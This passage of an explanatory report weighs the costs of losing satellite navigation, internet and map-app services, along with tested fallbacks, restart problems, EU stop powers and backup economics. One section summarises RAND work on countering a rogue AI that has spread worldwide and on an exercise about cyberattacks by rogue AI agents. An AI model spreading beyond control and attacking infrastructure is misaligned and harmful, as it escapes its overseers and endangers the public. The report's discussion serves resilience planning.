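Other assumptions probably make the estimated losses too high. In a separate scenario, someone jams satellite signals around the port of Dover for a day, and more than 850 lorries form a queue over 10 kilometres long. Flytkjær and Sabri put the possible loss at up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that normally pass through in a day. Most of those goods would presumably arrive late, and goods such as washing machines lose little of their value when they are delayed.

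The estimated loss is £1.42 billion for a 24-hour outage and averages £1.09 billion a day for a week-long one. This is consistent with the first day being the most expensive, but the difference is modest, and neither study models months of adaptation. Flytkjær and Sabri say older methods such as paper maps may give limited help because the outage is sudden and short.

### Shutting down networks and starting them again

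A wider shutdown would remove many of the fallbacks assumed in these estimates. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary paper for the research organisation RAND, considers drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer expects that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significantly harm people's well-being, because industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic control depend on it. He gives no figure because the harm would vary with which functions failed and for how long.

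The people fighting the AI would also lose the internet and have to coordinate without it. Vermeer sees the same problem with another option, detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground. This could damage people's ability to respond more than it damages the AI.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Such practice may help officials decide sooner, but the participants did not have to run a hospital or deliver food without a network.

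People would also have to restart the systems. *On Digital Ubiquity*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports that some computer scientists have begun to consider whether anyone could restart the internet after a total shutdown. Anyone restarting it would need to know what information had to be where, and how to get it there without the internet. The article says "it really isn't entirely clear" whether this could be done.

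Systems may need one another to start, which makes recovery difficult. Suppose a mobile mast needs mains electricity, the power company directs its repair crews by mobile phone, and the crews find the fault with a map that comes over the mobile network. Each works while the others do, but after a complete stop none can restart first unless it can work without the others for a while, for example with a battery at the mast or a paper map in the van.

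Facebook had a smaller failure of this kind in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command cut its data centres off from the internet and disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to repair the damage. The engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

Electricity companies have planned for decades how to restart a grid after a blackout. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators pay some stations to keep equipment for a "black start" without it. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators used black-start hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco to restore nearly all service within a day. A country that shut down only its own networks could get similar help from its neighbours, but no country could offer it if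 all of them had shut down the internet.

### A written fallback and a tested one

Many organisations have a written plan for staff to switch to manual working if a system fails, but having a plan doesn't show that staff can carry it out. A hypothetical courier firm illustrates what testing the plan adds.

| | Written plan | Tested plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If the app becomes unreliable" | Three drivers report the same false closure within an hour |
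| Who decides | "Management" | The shift supervisor, without asking anyone |
| Procedure | "Revert to manual routing" | The dispatcher sorts parcels by postcode, and drivers use the atlases in their vans |
| Result | None | 70% of normal deliveries on a Tuesday in March |

The result gives the firm a value for $F$. If the firm can deliver 70% of its parcels without the app, it should drop the app when the expected harm from the fault exceeds 30% of the app's normal value. A firm with only a written plan would have to guess $F$, probably during a crisis.

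Aviation has had an unplanned test of losing satellite signals. In 2022 something interfered with them around Denver and Dallas–Fort Worth airports for more than a day each. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) compared flight records and found that delays, diversions and cancellations did not differ significantly from the week before. Airliners have other navigation instruments, and controllers have radar. The result supports Flytkjær and Sabri's estimate that British aviation would lose only about £4 million in a week without satellites, although coping at two airports is much easier than coping across a whole country.

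Pilots' own skill is a different kind of fallback. The FAA has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots were a little rusty at controlling the aircraft but mostly competent. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and working out what to do next. Drivers who lost their navigation app could still steer, but they would presumably have similar trouble finding their way. The finding suggests that drills should make people choose the route as well as follow it.

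The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars, in the late 1990s. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. A skilled navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a narrow harbour. An officer who has had only a few hours of lessons may not be able to do this on a moving deck ten years later, after relying on electronic navigation in the meantime.

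Satellite timing has a ground-based backup that has worked during a real fault. On 26 January 2016, some GPS satellites began broadcasting a time signal that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, which triggered alarms in telecommunications networks. Chronos Technology, a British timing company, reported that the signal from a radio mast at Anthorn in Cumbria, which used an improved form of Loran called eLoran, remained correct. An independent clock let engineers both detect the GPS error and carry on without GPS.

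Flytkjær and Sabri seem to have confused that event with Galileo's 2019 failure. They quote Chronos as calling Galileo's week-long outage "one of the most significant service-affecting issues for GPS timing users", but the document they cite dates from 2016 and is about the GPS error.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have an exit plan for any outside technology service they use for an important function. They must identify alternatives and test the plan sufficiently. As a last resort, supervisors can make banks suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, but must give them time to carry out their exit plans.

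The law is too recent to have produced a good public example of a bank leaving a major cloud company in a hurry. An earlier British case shows that even a planned exit can go badly. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved about five million customers from the computer system of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data moved successfully, but the new system failed, and many customers couldn't reach their accounts. TSB took until December to return to normal, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. It had prepared for more than two years, but regulators found its testing and supplier checks inadequate.

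### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two powers to stop AI. One is a stop function that must bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement isn't yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

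Stopping a system in a safe state protects people from what it might do next, but doesn't give them another way to do the tasks it handled. The act mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require them.

The other power concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that complies doesn't have to give its users a replacement.

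If Google withdrew Gemini from the EU, users there would presumably lose Ask Maps too. But the systems that choose routes and predict travel times are specialised, so they probably don't count as general-purpose models.

The Digital Services Act covers Google Maps directly. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society, including serious effects on public security and health. A court can temporarily restrict access to a service if a continuing breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Lawmakers had mainly illegal and harmful content in mind, so the act is not well suited to errors such as a road wrongly shown as closed.

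| Rule | Power to stop a service | Covers a consumer map app? | Requires a fallback for users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A stop function for the people in charge, from 2027 or 2028 | Probably not | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can request a recall | Only the assistant | No |
| Digital Services Act | A court can restrict access in extreme cases | Yes | No |
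| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Supervisors can make banks suspend a supplier | No | Yes, for banks |
| South Korea's rules after the Kakao fire | None | Yes, if it is large enough | No, only backups of the service itself |

General product safety law might also let a European authority act against a dangerous app, though it is unclear how well rules about recalling consumer goods suit a free online map. None of these laws requires anyone to ensure that drivers can cope after a map app stops. The banking rules come closest to what the minister needs, because they include both a power to order a stop and a duty to prepare for one. The EU's rules would not have applied in Perthshire, because Britain has left the EU.

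### Paying for backups that may never be used

RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* claims that the $1 billion daily loss "far outweighs" the cost of backup systems. The comparison leaves out how likely the loss is. A country pays for a backup every year, even if an outage never happens.

In Britain, a usable eLoran system with three masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, according to the 2017 study by London Economics. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups, quotes that figure in *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017). If the masts would avert half of the £5.2 billion loss from a five-day outage, they are worth building if the chance of such an outage in those 15 years is above about 2%. If they would avert only a tenth, the chance has to be above about 10%.

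Users would also need receivers, which ordinary phones don't have. Fitting five million vehicles at an invented price of £100 each would add £500 million. Even if the system averted half the loss, the chance of an outage would then have to exceed about 21% to justify the total cost. Equipping a few hundred ports and telephone exchanges would be far cheaper, so a timing backup for them is much easier to justify than a backup in every van.

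Flytkjær and Sabri think suitable technology could cut the loss from a week-long outage by almost half, but companies may not buy it. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that firms have too little financial incentive to obtain reliable timing, given the wider damage from losing it. A phone company that loses reliable timing pays for its own repairs and perhaps some refunds, but not for the sales its customers miss. This is a reasonable argument for governments to fund or require some backups.

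The UK government published a framework for positioning and timing along with the 2023 loss estimates. It includes research on quantum navigation and options for a British regional satellite system. Better signals wouldn't correct a faulty map. A phone with three independent positioning systems would have located itself correctly on the U163 but still shown the A9 as closed.

Fallbacks for the map itself can be much cheaper. If the invented courier firm worked without its app for one day every quarter and delivered 70% of its parcels on those days, it would lose 1.2 days' deliveries a year, or about 0.5% of a 250-day working year. It could deliver some of the undelivered parcels the next day. These drills would keep its dispatchers in practice and show the firm its current value of $F$. But a rival that skipped them would avoid that loss, so a firm with thin margins may not hold drills unless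 its competitors have to as well.
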